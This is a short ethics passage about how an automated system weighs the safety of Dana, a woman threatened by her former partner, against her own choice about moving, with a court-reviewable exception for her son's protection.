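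The threat from Dana's former partner is the hardest case for any rule that favours her choice. At first, the system has good reason to ask her about moving, because it is unsure how much her sister and her job mean to her. It should keep asking even if it later becomes nearly certain that moving would be better for her, although the model's reasoning implies that it should then stop. She may not yet have decided what her safety is worth to her, and if she has, the decision is still hers. Her agency should work here as a limit on what the system may do to her, however high the risk.

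The limit covers Dana but not her son. If he is in grave danger, the system may have to get him out of the flat. A court should be able to examine that decision, because the system should not be the only judge of when the exception applies.

The system could guard Dana's door and offer her a month in the other town, with her flat, her job and her son's school place kept for her return. This would cost much more than moving her once, but by the end of the month she would know what it was like to live there, which neither she nor perhaps the system could have known beforehand. If she came home, the system would have to guard her door again.
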